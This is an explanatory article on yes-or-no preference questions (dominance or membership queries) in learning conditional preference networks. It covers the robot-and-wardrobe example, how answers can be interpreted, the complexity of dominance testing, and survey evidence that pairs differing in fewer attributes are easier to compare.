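# Asking a user whether one outcome is preferred to another: dominance (membership) queries in preference learning

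## What is being asked when a program asks whether one outcome is preferred to another?

Preference elicitation means finding out what a person wants by asking them questions. Software does it when it recommends a flight, helps a customer configure a computer, or divides goods among the bidders in an auction. One of the simplest questions it can ask is a yes-or-no question about two fully described alternatives: does the person prefer the first to the second? Researchers who study preferences sometimes call this a dominance query. Learning theorists, who study how much information an algorithm needs to identify something unknown, call it a membership query, because they treat a person's preferences as a set of pairs and the question is whether a given pair belongs to that set.

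### Susan's wardrobe

Koriche and Zanuttini (2010), in *Learning Conditional Preference Networks*, imagine a robopsychologist named Susan who is always late for evening ceremonies and lets her domestic robot put together an outfit from whatever is clean. At first, the robot has no information about her taste. It can observe what she does with its suggestions and ask her simple questions.

An outfit has six attributes, which are features with a fixed set of possible values. Here each attribute has two: the coat is a trench or a parka, the hat large or small, the jacket black or white, the pants black or white, the shirt red or white, and the shoes heels or flats. An outcome has one value for every attribute, so here it is a complete outfit. "White jacket and black pants" is not an outcome because it leaves four attributes open and fits sixteen outfits. There are 2⁶ = 64 outcomes and 64 × 63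 / 2 = 2,016 pairs to compare.

The robot is trying to learn Susan's preference relation, which is the set of all ordered pairs (o, o′) such that Susan strictly prefers o to o′, written o ≻ o′. The relation must be irreflexive, meaning that Susan never prefers an outfit to itself, and transitive, meaning that if she prefers o to o′ and o′ to o″, she prefers o to o″. She need not rank every pair. Two outfits are incomparable if she prefers neither and does not judge them equally good. If she does judge them equally good, she is indifferent between them. A strict preference relation does not distinguish these two cases, because in both it contains neither (o, o′) nor (o′, o).

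### How a few rules order many outfits

Writing the relation out pair by pair is impractical, so the robot needs something shorter. The conditional preference network, or CP-net, is a widely studied candidate. Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues (2004), in *CP-nets*, gave the standard account of it and used an earlier version of the evening-dress example, with only jacket, pants and shirt. A CP-net is a graph with a table attached to each attribute. An arrow from jacket to shirt means that the colour of the jacket can change which shirt Susan prefers, and jacket is then a parent of shirt. The table for an attribute states which value she prefers for given values of the parents. Susan's CP-net has two arrows, from jacket to shirt and from pants to shirt, and six rules:

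| Attribute | Condition | Susan prefers |
|---|---|---|
| Jacket | none | black to white |
| Pants | none | black to white |
| Shirt | jacket and pants both black | red to white |
| Shirt | jacket and pants both white | red to white |
| Shirt | black jacket, white pants | white to red |
| Shirt | white jacket, black pants | white to red |

A red shirt adds some colour when the jacket and pants match, while a white one looks more sober when they differ. This CP-net is complete because its tables give a preference for every combination of parent values. Coat, hat and shoes do not appear in it, and Koriche and Zanuttini call such attributes irrelevant.

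Every rule carries the qualification "other things equal", often written in Latin as *ceteris paribus*. Boutilier and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Hansson, who told his wife that a round table was better than a square one for their living room. He meant a round table was better than a square one of much the same height, wood and price. Similarly, the first row of Susan's preference table compares only outfits that are alike except for the jacket. A pair of outcomes that differ in exactly one attribute is a swap, and the values they share are its context. The jacket row determines the preference for 32 swaps, one for each way of filling in the other five attributes, and the six rows together determine it for 96.

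Rules about single attributes can also determine preferences between outfits that differ in several. Suppose Susan is wearing black pants, a white jacket and a red shirt. Changing the shirt to white is an improvement by the last row, because her jacket and pants differ in colour. Changing the jacket to black is then an improvement by the first row. Since preference is transitive, Susan prefers the final outfit to the original, although no row of the table compares the two. A series of changes to one attribute at a time, each of which improves the outcome, is called an improving sequence. In a CP-net, one outcome dominates another exactly when an improving sequence leads from the second to the first. The order of the changes matters. If Susan had changed the jacket first, her jacket and pants would both have been black, and changing the shirt from red to white would then have made the outfit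 worse.

Chaining the rules sometimes implies more than one would expect. In another example from Boutilier and colleagues, a diner prefers fish soup to vegetable soup, white wine with the fish soup and red wine with the vegetable soup. Those three rules put all four dinners in a single order: fish with white, fish with red, vegetable with red, vegetable with white. Fish soup with its less preferred wine therefore ranks above vegetable soup with its preferred wine. The diner never said this, but it follows from the soup rule, which holds whatever the wine. In general, a CP-net treats violating a preference about a parent variable as worse than violating one about its child.

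The rules leave other pairs of outfits unordered. For example, one outfit has a white jacket and black pants, another has a black jacket and white pants, and both have a white shirt. Each has the preferred color for either the jacket or the pants, but not both, and the table has no rule for which matters more, so neither outfit dominates. The eight combinations of jacket, pants and shirt form 28 pairs, and the rules order 24 of them.

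When the coat, hat and shoes are included again, the CP-net orders only 192 of the 2,016 pairs of complete outfits. No rule allows a change of hat, so no improving sequence connects two outfits with different hats, even when one has the better jacket and they are otherwise the same. Someone who does not care about hats would presumably still want the black jacket, whichever hat came with it. Leaving an attribute out of a CP-net is therefore not quite the same as recording that the person is indifferent to it, and the person may have a preference between two outcomes that the model treats as incomparable.

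### Why learning theory calls it membership

The term "membership query" comes from *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988). In that paper, a learner has to identify an unknown set from a given list of candidates, and it can put certain kinds of question to an oracle, a source that always answers correctly. To succeed, the learner must eventually stop and name exactly the right set in a single guess, a criterion called exact identification. Angluin also discusses a separate criterion that allows the answer to be nearly right, or right with high probability.

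Angluin defines six kinds of question, two of which matter here. In a membership query, the learner presents a single element and asks whether it belongs to the unknown set. The answer is yes or no, one bit of information. In an equivalence query, the learner presents a whole set and asks whether it is the unknown one. If it is not, the oracle also returns a counterexample, an element that is in one of the two sets but not the other. The learner cannot choose the counterexample, and a method counts as successful only if it works for any counterexample the oracle might return.

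Angluin illustrates these queries with comparisons between poker hands. The unknown set consists of all ordered pairs of hands in which the first beats the second. A membership query might present a hand with a pair of twos followed by a hand with a pair of jacks, and the answer would be no. An equivalence query might propose the set of all pairs in which the first hand has two or three cards of equal value. This is wrong, and the twos and jacks are a counterexample because they fit the description although the first hand loses. Another counterexample is a queen-high hand followed by a jack-high hand, which does not fit the description although the first hand wins.

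The preference question has the same form as the poker question, with outfits in place of hands and Susan in place of the rules. The unknown set is her preference relation, which consists of ordered pairs of outfits, and asking "do you prefer o to o′?" is asking whether the pair (o, o′) belongs to that set. Koriche and Zanuttini use the learning theorists' term, "membership queries", and add in a footnote that these questions can also be seen as "dominance queries". The order within the pair matters. If Susan says no to (o, o′), the robot cannot conclude that she would say yes to (o′, o), since the two outfits may be incomparable.

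An equivalence query is harder to picture in a conversation, because the robot would literally have to show Susan a graph with its tables and ask whether they describe what she likes. Angluin remarks that it may be unreasonable to expect a human expert to answer such questions correctly. Angluin sees a different obstacle for membership queries. An expert can reasonably classify a case, but the program first has to produce the case in full, which is hard if the cases are, say, X-rays of possible tumours. This is not a problem for outfits, which the robot can describe in full.

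Koriche and Zanuttini use Susan's behaviour in place of a literal equivalence query. The robot dresses her according to its current CP-net. If she is unhappy with the outfit, she changes one item before leaving, and the robot's outfit and hers together form a counterexample. The robot asks its membership queries the following morning. Susan thus answers the equivalence query without being asked anything, but she also chooses which pair the robot learns about, whereas the robot chooses the pair in a membership query.

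### A question for a person and a question for a model

"Dominance query" has another meaning, which is more common in the literature on CP-nets. Boutilier and colleagues use the term for the question of whether a given CP-net implies that one outcome is preferred to another. A computer answers this question by looking for an improving sequence, and no user takes part. For example, *Rank Pruning for Dominance Queries in CP-Nets* (2017) compares how long seven functions took to answer the same 1,000 queries at each problem size. The queries were randomly generated, ten for each of 100 random CP-nets that did not describe any person's preferences.

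It helps to reserve "dominance query" for the question put to a person and to call the computation a "dominance test". Allen, Goldsmith and colleagues (2017), in *Uniform Random Generation and Dominance Testing for CP-Nets*, define the test as a decision problem whose input is a CP-net and two outcomes. But usage varies. Alanazi, Mouhoub and Zilles (2018), in *The Complexity of Learning of Acyclic Conditional Preference Networks*, ask users membership queries and put dominance queries to the CP-net. Koriche and Zanuttini, in the abstract of the earlier conference version of their work, *Learning Conditional Preference Networks with Queries*, describe each example exchanged with the user as "a dominance test", whereas Allen and colleagues use the phrase for the computation.

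The distinction matters because a dominance query and a dominance test can give different answers. Suppose the robot has so far learned only that Susan prefers black jackets. Asked whether she prefers the red shirt to the white one with a black jacket and black pants, Susan says yes. The dominance test on the robot's CP-net returns no, because that CP-net has no rule about shirts. The robot learns from such disagreements that its model needs work. A dominance query also takes a person's time and attention, while a dominance test takes computing time, which is considerable for some CP-nets.

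"Membership query" has a second meaning in work on combinatorial auctions, where people bid on bundles of goods because a left shoe is worth little without the right one. In *Preference Elicitation and Query Learning*, Blum, Jackson and colleagues (2004) use "membership query", or "value query", for a question that asks a bidder how much they would pay for one particular bundle. Lahaie and Parkes (2004), in *Applying Learning Algorithms to Preference Elicitation*, call value queries and membership queries "clear analogs".

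Calling a request for a bundle's value a membership query is defensible. A set is equivalent to a function that returns yes or no for every element, and if the function can return numbers instead, asking for its value at one point is a natural extension of a membership query. But the person answering has a different task, because they must put a figure on a single bundle rather than compare two. Two figures settle a comparison (a bundle worth $100 to the bidder beats one worth $50), but no number of comparisons between bundles will produce a price. Results about the effort of answering one kind of question therefore do not automatically apply to the other.

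### Why ask at all

If the robot had unlimited access to Susan, it could ask her about every pair. Six attributes with two values each give 2,016 pairs, which would take her more than five and a half hours at ten seconds an answer. Ten such attributes give 1,024 outcomes and 523,776 pairs, or about sixty days of answering without a break. The same group first described CP-nets in *Reasoning With Conditional Ceteris Paribus Preference Statements* (Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues, 1999), where they said that comparing all pairs directly is generally infeasible because the number of outcomes grows exponentially with the number of attributes and because complete outcomes are complicated for a person to compare.

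Guessing the model is no better, because the number of possible CP-nets grows very quickly with the number of attributes. The tutorial *CP-nets* (Allen, Goldsmith and Rossi, 2016) gives the counts for two-valued attributes: 2 CP-nets for one attribute, 12 for two, 488 for three, 481,776 for four, and about 4 × 10²¹ for six. *Counting, Ranking, and Randomly Generating CP-nets* (Allen, Goldsmith and Mattei, 2014) derives them, and the case of two attributes, say jacket and shirt, is small enough to check by hand. The graph has no arrow, an arrow from jacket to shirt, or an arrow from shirt to jacket. Without an arrow, each attribute has one rule that can go either way, which makes four CP-nets. With an arrow, the parent still has one rule, but the child has two. Those two must point in opposite directions, because otherwise the child would not depend on the parent, so the child has two possible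 tables. That makes four CP-nets for each direction of the arrow, and twelve altogether.

These counts are low because they cover only CP-nets whose graph has no cycles and whose tables are complete for every attribute. Susan's CP-net has no tables for coat, hat and shoes, so it is not included in the count for six attributes.

In the original approach of Boutilier and colleagues, a user like Susan writes the tables herself, naming the parents of each attribute and then stating a preference for each combination of the parents' values. The 2016 tutorial includes the question "Why can't we just ask people what they want?" and lists introspection among the limitations of existing proposals. According to Koriche and Zanuttini, the difficulty with this approach is that nobody usually knows the graph in advance, so someone has to discover which attributes depend on which. They add that recommender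 systems may describe products by thousands of attributes, of which only a small fraction matter to any one customer.

Susan answers a dominance query by looking at two outfits and saying whether she prefers the first. This requires less of her, because she does not need to know what a parent is or that her taste in shirts depends on her jacket and pants. The robot has to work out those dependencies.

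How many questions are worth asking also depends on how the answers will be used. An auctioneer who only needs a good allocation can often stop early. Blum and colleagues describe a collector who will pay $100 for a complete set of items and at most $50 if even one is missing, while the only other bidder will pay at most $50 for the whole set. The collector should get everything, and the auctioneer doesn't need to find out what either bidder would pay for the many smaller bundles. Susan's robot can stop early less easily, because the set of clean clothes changes from one ceremony to the next and the robot has to be ready for any set.

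## What do "yes" and "no" establish about the user's preferences?

Suppose for now that Susan always answers truthfully and that her taste does not change. A yes to the pair (o, o′) then shows that the pair is in her preference relation, and a no shows that it is not.

If Susan says yes when asked whether she prefers o to o′, she does not prefer o′ to o. If she preferred each to the other, transitivity would imply that she preferred o to itself, which irreflexivity rules out. If she says no, she may prefer o′ to o, find the two outfits incomparable or, if the model allows for indifference, like them equally well.

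### Asking in both directions

After a no, the robot can ask the same question the other way round. There are four possible pairs of answers:

| Does she prefer o to o′? | Does she prefer o′ to o? | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| yes | no | She prefers o |
| no | yes | She prefers o′ |
| no | no | She prefers neither: the two are incomparable, or she is indifferent |
| yes | yes | Contradiction, so something has gone wrong |

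Alanazi and colleagues call the last case, two yeses, "an impossible inconsistency". Either one of the answers was wrong, Susan changed her mind in between, or her preferences do not form a strict preference relation. A robot cannot determine which from the answers alone.

Asking the reverse question after a yes is therefore useful only as a weak check for errors. Suppose Susan prefers o. If she answers only the second question wrongly, the robot gets two yeses and can detect the error. If she answers only the first wrongly, it gets two noes, the same answers she would give if she did not rank the pair. If she answers both wrongly, the robot records the opposite of her preference.

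### What follows without asking

If Susan says yes to (o, o′) and to (o′, o″), transitivity implies a yes to (o, o″). Each of these three preferences rules out its reverse, so her two answers settle six questions. If Susan ranked all 64 outfits strictly, 63 well-chosen yeses would settle all 2,016 pairs, but the robot would have to know the ranking already to choose those 63 questions.

Sorting methods get part of the saving without that knowledge by choosing each comparison based on earlier answers. Alanazi and colleagues use sorting for attributes with more than two values. Sorting m values takes on the order of m log m questions, whereas asking about every pair takes m(m − 1)/2. For eight shirt colours, which form 28 pairs, merge sort, a standard method, needs at most 17 questions.

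But sorting works only if Susan has a preference between every two colours, because it treats each "no" as a preference for the other colour. In an example from Koriche and Zanuttini, when her jacket and pants match, Susan might prefer both a blue shirt and a green one to a white one, but have no preference between blue and green. If asked whether she prefers blue to green, she would say no, and a sorting program would put green first.

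Noes cannot be chained in the same way. Suppose Susan's preferences are exactly those in her CP-net, which has no rule about hats. She does not prefer a black jacket with a small hat to a black jacket with a large hat, and she does not prefer a black jacket with a large hat to a white jacket with a small hat. Yet she does prefer a black jacket with a small hat to a white jacket with a small hat. A yes and a no together can rule out another preference. If Susan prefers o to o′ but not to o″, then she cannot prefer o′ to o″, because she would then prefer o to o″ too.

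### Indifferent or incomparable?

Two noes show that Susan prefers neither outcome to the other, but they do not show why. In another example from Koriche and Zanuttini, she is booking flights to conferences and prefers to fly direct at night because she wants to sleep. On a day flight she has no strict preference, because sometimes she likes to stretch her legs in a transit airport and sometimes she wants a shorter journey. Her CP-net therefore has no rule about stops on day flights. Alanazi and colleagues also use a missing rule for a film fan who prefers one actor to another in comedies and otherwise considers them "equally preferable". Both CP-nets lack a rule in the same way, even though Susan seems to have reasons on both sides and the film fan seems to be indifferent.

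Koriche and Zanuttini distinguish indifference from incomparability. A rule of indifference would state that, other things being equal, the user likes two values equally. They take a missing rule to mean that the user cannot compare the values. The distinction affects what the robot can infer. If Susan is indifferent between o and o′ and prefers o″ to o′, she must also prefer o″ to o, but if she cannot compare o and o′, her preference for o″ over o′ implies nothing about o″ and o.

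This sometimes lets the robot tell indifference from incomparability. Suppose Susan has no preference between two daytime flights in business class, one direct and one with a stop. She prefers economy on daytime flights, so moving the flight with a stop to economy improves it. If she was indifferent between the original flights, she must prefer the improved flight to the direct one. If she still says no when asked whether she prefers it, the original flights were incomparable. A yes could mean that they were either equal or incomparable to her, because the improvement might be enough to decide between flights that she could not compare before.

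The robot could instead ask whether one outcome is "at least as good as" the other, the relation Boutilier and colleagues use to define the rest. A person strictly prefers o to o′ if o is at least as good as o′ but not the reverse, and is indifferent if each is at least as good as the other. If the robot asks in both directions, two yeses mean indifference and two noes mean incomparability. All four pairs of answers then have a meaning, so none of them exposes an error. Boutilier and colleagues, however, assume that a person can rank every pair of outcomes, so under that assumption two noes to "do you prefer it?" could only mean indifference.

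A program that records every such pair of noes as indifference can end up with a contradiction. Boutilier and colleagues give an abstract example, which can be restated with clothes. Someone prefers a red shirt to a white one with a black jacket, and a white shirt to a red one with a white jacket. The program records her as indifferent between the jackets when the shirt is the same. These preferences imply that she prefers the black jacket and red shirt to the black jacket and white shirt, which she likes exactly as much as the white jacket and white shirt. She prefers the white jacket and white shirt to the white jacket and red shirt, which she likes exactly as much as the black jacket and red shirt. She would therefore have to prefer the black jacket and red shirt to itself.

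If the jackets are incomparable instead, the two links of indifference disappear and the two preferences about shirts are consistent. Boutilier and colleagues conclude that nobody with such preferences about shirts can be indifferent between the jackets, other things equal. Koriche and Zanuttini give this risk of contradiction as one reason why learning CP-nets with indifference is far from easy, and they leave that learning problem open.

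### When one question is enough

One question is enough to learn Susan's preference between two outcomes if the robot already knows that she prefers one to the other, but not which. A complete CP-net guarantees this for swaps, because the table for the attribute that changes has a rule for every context. A no then means that she prefers the other outcome, so half of all possible questions about swaps are redundant. For jacket, pants and shirt, 12 questions give the same information as all 24. Even a complete CP-net can leave outcomes unordered if they differ in several attributes, so a no does not always reveal a preference between them.

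Suppose a robot wrongly assumes that Susan's CP-net is complete. If it only asks whether she prefers a direct flight to one with a stop, she says yes for night flights and no for day flights, so the robot records that she prefers to stop on day flights. If it only asks the reverse, she says no in both cases, and the robot records that she always prefers to fly direct. Both conclusions are false because she prefers neither option on day flights, and which one the robot reaches depends only on which of the two questions it asks.

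Asking in both directions avoids this mistake but takes more questions. Alanazi and colleagues bound the number for tree-shaped CP-nets, which have no cycles and at most one parent for each attribute. Let n be the number of attributes, each with two values, and e the number of arrows. If the CP-net is complete, their algorithm needs at most 2n + e log₂ n questions: two for each attribute to detect whether it has a parent, and up to log₂ n more to find each parent. If the CP-net may be incomplete, the algorithm asks every question in both directions, and the bound doubles to 4n + 2e log₂ n. For 16 attributes and 10 arrows, the bound rises from 72 questions to 144.

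Some of the increase is unavoidable. Alanazi and colleagues also calculate the teaching dimension, which is the number of answers that someone who already knew the CP-net would have to reveal, in the worst case, to rule out all the others. No method that uses only membership queries can guarantee success with fewer. When questions are restricted to swaps, the teaching dimension for tree-shaped CP-nets is 2n if they are all complete and 4n if some may be incomplete. The argument for 4n uses a person with no preferences, who answers no to every question. Each no leaves the reverse preference possible, so the robot must also ask the reverse question.

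The other term, for finding parents, need not double. To find a parent, the robot only has to discover which attribute changes the answer to a fixed question, and a change from yes to no reveals a parent whatever the no means. Koriche and Zanuttini's algorithm for tree-shaped CP-nets, which also handles incomplete tables, therefore asks four questions about each relevant attribute but searches for its parent in only one direction. It needs at most four times the number of relevant attributes plus e⌈log₂ n⌉ membership queries, but it also uses equivalence queries. In either algorithm, the robot could also save questions by skipping the reverse question after a yes.

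### Allowing a third answer, or forcing a choice

Guerin, Allen and Goldsmith, in *Learning CP-net Preferences Online from User Queries*, combine the two directions in one question. Their running example is a program that helps a customer choose a guitar. It shows her two guitars, and she can say that she prefers the first, prefers the second, or is unable to state a preference. These answers correspond to the three consistent rows of the table above. The program assumes that she would give the same answer again, so it asks about each pair only once and cannot detect the contradiction in the fourth row.

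"Unable to state a preference" is also vaguer than two noes. The customer may be indifferent, find the guitars incomparable, or not know enough about guitars to say. Guerin and colleagues treat the answer as a sign that the outcomes are incomparable. Their experiments cannot show whether people would use it this way, because the answers came from randomly generated CP-nets.

Even in these simulations, the third answer does not quite mean "incomparable". To save computing time, the simulated customer compares the outcomes only on attributes where they differ but agree on all of the attribute's ancestors (its parents, their parents and so on). It prefers the first outcome if that outcome has the better value on all of these attributes, and gives the third answer if each outcome has the better value on some of them.

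This shortcut can produce a preference that the CP-net does not imply. Boutilier and colleagues describe a diner who prefers a meat main course to fish, whose preferred soup depends on the main course, and whose preferred wine depends on the soup. Their CP-net does not determine whether meat with the less preferred soup and wine is better than fish with the preferred ones. The simulated customer would compare only the main courses and choose the meal with meat.

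A forced choice also has two answers, but picking the second outcome looks like a preference for it, whereas Susan's answering no to "do you prefer the first?" doesn't imply that she prefers the second. One forced choice settles the pair if she has a strict preference, but if she has none, she must still pick, and the robot records a preference that does not exist.

Guerin and colleagues' program begins with forced choices between values of a single attribute. It asks, for example, whether the customer generally prefers gold guitars or red ones. If the simulated customer's CP-net favours each colour equally often, she picks one at random. The program records her pick as a default rule, which stays in the final model if later questions never settle her colour preference.

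| Format | What it can record | What it cannot tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| One yes/no question | Whether she prefers o to o′ | After a no: preferring o′, indifference and incomparability |
| Yes/no in both directions | A preference for o, for o′ or for neither, and some errors | Indifference and incomparability |
| First, second or unable to state a preference | A preference for o, for o′ or for neither | Indifference, incomparability and not knowing |
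| Forced choice | Which outcome she picked | A real preference and an arbitrary pick |

### When a truthful "yes" does not fit the model

A truthful yes can also cause problems if the robot assumes that Susan's preferences are exactly those of some CP-net. Suppose there are two attributes, each with value 1 or 0, and a person prefers 1 to 0 for each, whatever the value of the other. If outcomes are written as pairs of values, 11 is best and 00 is worst. The CP-net leaves 10 and 01 incomparable, just as Susan's CP-net leaves two outfits incomparable when one has the better jacket and the other has the better pants.

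The person may well rank them. Lang and Mengin, in *The Complexity of Learning Separable ceteris paribus Preferences*, suggest reading the first attribute as getting rich and the second as having beautiful weather tomorrow. Most people would presumably rather get rich and have rain than have beautiful weather and not get rich, which gives the full ranking 11, 10, 01, 00.

No CP-net implies this ranking. An improving sequence from 01 to 10 changes one attribute at a time, so it must pass through 11 or 00. This person prefers 11 to 10 and 01 to 00, so either route includes a change for the worse. The same reasoning applies to any two neighbours in a ranking that differ in more than one attribute, because no outcome lies between them for the sequence to pass through. A CP-net can therefore imply a complete ranking only if each outcome differs from the next in exactly one attribute, as the four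 dinners of soup and wine did.

Two attributes give four outcomes, which have 24 strict rankings, and eight of these meet the condition. Each of the eight CP-nets with one arrow implies a different one of those eight rankings. Another eight rankings each fit one of the four CP-nets without an arrow, which leaves one pair of outcomes unordered. The last eight rank two outcomes that differ on both attributes, such as 10 and 01, above the other two, and they fit no acyclic CP-net. In Koriche and Zanuttini's example of this last kind, Susan mainly wants her jacket and pants to differ in colour, so each is a parent of the other.

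"Incomparable" thus has a different meaning for a CP-net than for a person. Boutilier and colleagues define a CP-net as implying a preference only if every ranking that satisfies its rules contains that preference. The CP-net leaves 10 and 01 incomparable because some of those rankings place 10 above 01 and others place 01 above 10. According to Lang and Mengin, a user who states a CP-net expresses only part of her preferences. The missing part can matter if 11 is unavailable because, as Boutilier and colleagues note, she then has to choose between 10 and 01, and her separate preferences about the two attributes don't determine which she prefers.

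Suppose the robot starts with the twelve complete CP-nets without cycles for two attributes and first asks whether the person prefers 10 to 01. She truthfully says yes. Only five of the twelve imply that preference, so the robot discards the other seven, including the one that correctly describes her preferences about each attribute. Each of the remaining five is wrong about at least one swap: four imply that she prefers 10 to 11, and the fifth implies that she prefers 00 to 01. When the robot then asks about the swaps, her truthful answers eliminate these five too, leaving no candidates. The robot can't distinguish this from a case where she made a mistake. If it had asked only about the four swaps, it would have found the right CP-net but never learned that she also ranks 10 above 01.

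Lang and Mengin raise this objection to an earlier method by Athienitou and Dimopoulos (2007), which looks for a CP-net that implies every comparison the user has made. For this ranking, such a method can only return failure. Lang and Mengin propose two looser requirements. A CP-net is strongly compatible with a set of comparisons if at least one ranking satisfies its rules and agrees with all of the comparisons. It is weakly compatible if each comparison, taken separately, agrees with at least one ranking that satisfies its rules.

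Weak compatibility suits comparisons from several people. Everyone in a group may prefer being invited to a fine dinner over not being invited, and getting a $50 award over getting none, while some prefer the dinner to the award and others prefer the award to the dinner. No single ranking can contain both preferences between the dinner and the award, but each fits the same CP-net.

Under either requirement, the yes about 10 and 01 no longer rules out the right CP-net, but it adds nothing to that CP-net either. The program has learned that the person prefers 10, yet the two outcomes are still incomparable in its model. Both requirements also make the computation harder. For CP-nets without arrows, Lang and Mengin show that a program can check in polynomial time whether some CP-net implies all the comparisons, but deciding whether a strongly or weakly compatible one exists is NP-complete, so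 no known method is fast in every case.

Another option is a model that can express which attribute matters more. Lang and Mengin point to TCP-nets, an extension of CP-nets. Gimenez and Mengin describe lexicographic preference trees, which compare two outcomes on the most important attribute first and move on to the next only if the outcomes agree on it. If wealth matters more than weather, 10 beats 01. Such a tree ranks every pair of different outcomes, so a robot that assumes the user's preferences fit one can take a no as the reverse preference for any pair, not just swaps. But it will be wrong about anyone who finds two outcomes incomparable.

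## Which pairs of outcomes should the user be asked about?

Susan's robot can choose any of 2,016 pairs of outfits for its next question. Koriche and Zanuttini let it ask only about swaps, so the two outfits always differ in a single item. Guerin and colleagues draw pairs at random, so the two guitars their program shows a customer usually differ in several ways. The choice of pair affects how hard the question is to answer, how hard the answer is to interpret, and what the program can learn from it.

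### One difference at a time

In a swap, Susan compares two outcomes that differ in only one way. This is useful to the robot because her answer corresponds to a single entry in a single table. Koriche and Zanuttini prove in a lemma that, in an acyclic CP-net, one outcome of a swap dominates the other if and only if one of the rules directly ranks them that way.

If a rule ranks the two outcomes, dominance follows directly. The converse needs a proof, because an improving sequence from a white shirt to a red one might also change the jacket, then the shirt, and then the jacket back. Both jacket changes would have to be improvements, so Susan would have to prefer a white jacket to a black one and also a black jacket to a white one. Her jacket preference has no parents, so it can't change with the rest of the outfit, and such a sequence is impossible.

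The same reasoning works in general. Because the graph has no cycles, the sequence changes at least one attribute whose parents all stay fixed. The same row of that attribute's table governs all its changes, so it can never return to its original value. The two outfits differ only in the shirt, so this attribute must be the shirt. The shirt's parents therefore stay fixed, and the change of shirt is an improvement according to one row of the shirt's table.

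The robot can predict Susan's answer to a swap by looking up that row, which takes time linear in the size of the CP-net. Her answer to a swap can also fill in a row. If the robot already knows that only the jacket and pants affect her choice of shirt, one yes about shirts tells it her preference in eight swaps, one for each combination of coat, hat and shoes.

The lemma can fail if the graph has cycles. An example in *The Computational Complexity of Dominance and Consistency in CP-Nets* (Goldsmith, Lang and colleagues, 2014) amounts to someone who wants a shirt that matches the jacket but a jacket that contrasts with the shirt. Starting in a black jacket and black shirt, this person changes to a white jacket, then a white shirt, then a black jacket and then a black shirt. Each change improves the outfit, yet the last one brings back the first outfit. Every outfit therefore dominates itself,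 and the model implies that every swap makes the outfit both better and worse.

If Susan's preferences are exactly those of an acyclic CP-net, the robot needs to ask only about swaps because, as Koriche and Zanuttini point out, whenever its CP-net is wrong, it is wrong about at least one swap. With ten two-valued attributes, 5,120 of the 523,776 pairs are swaps, so the robot can ignore about 99% of the possible questions.

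### Checking an arbitrary pair

When two outcomes differ in several attributes, the robot needs a dominance test to compare Susan's answer with its model. The test searches for an improving sequence, which may change an attribute and later change it back. Suppose someone prefers a black jacket to a white one, pants that match the jacket, and a shirt that matches the pants. Does a black jacket with black pants and a white shirt dominate a white jacket with black pants and a black shirt?

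It does, but the sequence is not obvious. Starting from the second outfit, the wearer changes to white pants to match the jacket, then to a white shirt to match the pants, then to a black jacket, and then back to black pants. The pants have to change twice even though they are black in both outfits. With longer chains of dependence, the length of the shortest sequence can grow with the square of the number of attributes.

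This CP-net is a tree, and for two-valued trees Boutilier and colleagues give a test that needs no backtracking. It starts from the supposedly worse outcome and works up from the bottom of the tree. At each step it sets aside any attribute at the bottom whose value already matches the supposedly better outcome, then changes an attribute that can be improved and has no improvable descendants. Its running time grows with the square of the number of attributes. Bigot, Fargier and colleagues (2013) reduced this to linear time in *Probabilistic Conditional Preference Networks* by working out how often each attribute has to change.

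On other graphs, the test can be NP-hard. Boutilier and colleagues show this for acyclic CP-nets with two-valued attributes, even when there is at most one directed path between any two attributes. Their proof uses attributes with up to six parents, and *Complexity Results for Preference Aggregation over (m)CP-nets* (2018) reduces that to three. In 2018 it was still unknown whether every yes answer in an acyclic CP-net has a proof short enough to check quickly.

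Goldsmith and colleagues proved that with cycles the problem becomes PSPACE-complete, even if no outcome dominates itself. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, but possibly only after a very long time. It contains every problem in NP, and most computer scientists believe that it also contains harder ones. The proof uses planning problems, in which a program looks for a series of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal. It translates these problems into dominance tests, so a fast method for testing dominance would also solve planning problems quickly.

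These results describe the hardest cases, and many pairs are easier. The test in *Constrained Optimization with Qualitative Preferences* (2021), which splits the problem into smaller ones, can reject some pairs after a single check. Susan's robot can also do much of its job without comparing two particular outfits. To pick the best outfit from whatever is clean, it goes through the attributes, parents first, and gives each the best available value. But it faces the same difficulty when it has to say which of two particular outfits she prefers, even if the questions it learned from were simple.

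### Do people find small differences easier?

Koriche and Zanuttini also restrict the robot to swaps to spare Susan effort. They cite a 1978 article by Green and Srinivasan for the observation that people can meaningfully compare outcomes that differ on only a few attributes. The article is about conjoint analysis, a market-research method that infers the value of a product's features from people's judgements of whole products. Koriche and Zanuttini's own paper is mathematical and does not test the observation on people.

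Better evidence comes from discrete choice experiments, surveys in which people repeatedly choose between described alternatives. Jonker, Donkers and colleagues (2018), in *Attribute level overlap (and color coding) can reduce task complexity*, recruited 3,320 Dutch adults and randomly assigned them to five versions of a survey. Each person saw 21 pairs of imaginary health states and said which state in each pair they preferred. A state had five attributes (mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression), each with five levels of severity. In two versions, the states in a pair differed on all five attributes. In the other three, they had the same level on three attributes, which researchers call overlap, and differed on two.

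| Attributes that differ | Presentation | Dropped out during the choices |
|---|---|---|
| Five | Plain | 13.7% |
| Five | Darker purple for worse levels | 9.8% |
| Two | Plain | 9.6% |
| Two | Differences highlighted | 8.2% |
| Two | Darker purple for worse levels | 7.3% |

Overlap alone cut the dropout rate by 30% and increased the consistency of people's choices by 30%. Overlap and colour together increased consistency by more than 60%. Consistency here is a factor in the statistical model, which gives each health state a score, multiplies it by this factor, adds random noise, and assumes that people choose the state with the higher total. The larger the factor, the less the noise matters. If someone would choose the higher-scoring state 70% of the time, a 30% increase in the factor raises that to 75%, and a 60% increase raises it to about 80%. This is a worthwhile gain, but it doesn't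 mean that people contradicted themselves 30% less often.

Difficult questions also affect whose preferences a survey collects. People who dropped out of the plain version with five differences averaged 55 years old, compared with 48 for those who finished, and 55% of them were in the lowest education group, compared with 32% of those who finished. Jonker and colleagues kept recruiting until each version had a representative sample, but quotas by age and education can't guarantee that the replacements had the same preferences as the people who dropped out.

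Jonker, Donkers and colleagues, in *Effect of Level Overlap and Color Coding on Attribute Non-Attendance*, also estimated how many of the five attributes people considered. Overlap or colour coding alone raised the number to three, and the two together raised it to four. Chrzan and Yardley (2024) also found less response error with overlap, according to *How to Level Up Your Next Conjoint Analysis Project*, a guide from Sawtooth Software, which sells survey software.

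These results support the claim about few differences, but they do not fully support the case for swaps, because the experiment compared two differences with five and did not test whether one is easier than two. Purple shading alone reduced dropout by almost as much as overlap did, which suggests that part of the difficulty is finding the differences. If so, a robot that shows Susan two complete outfits should probably point out how they differ.

 

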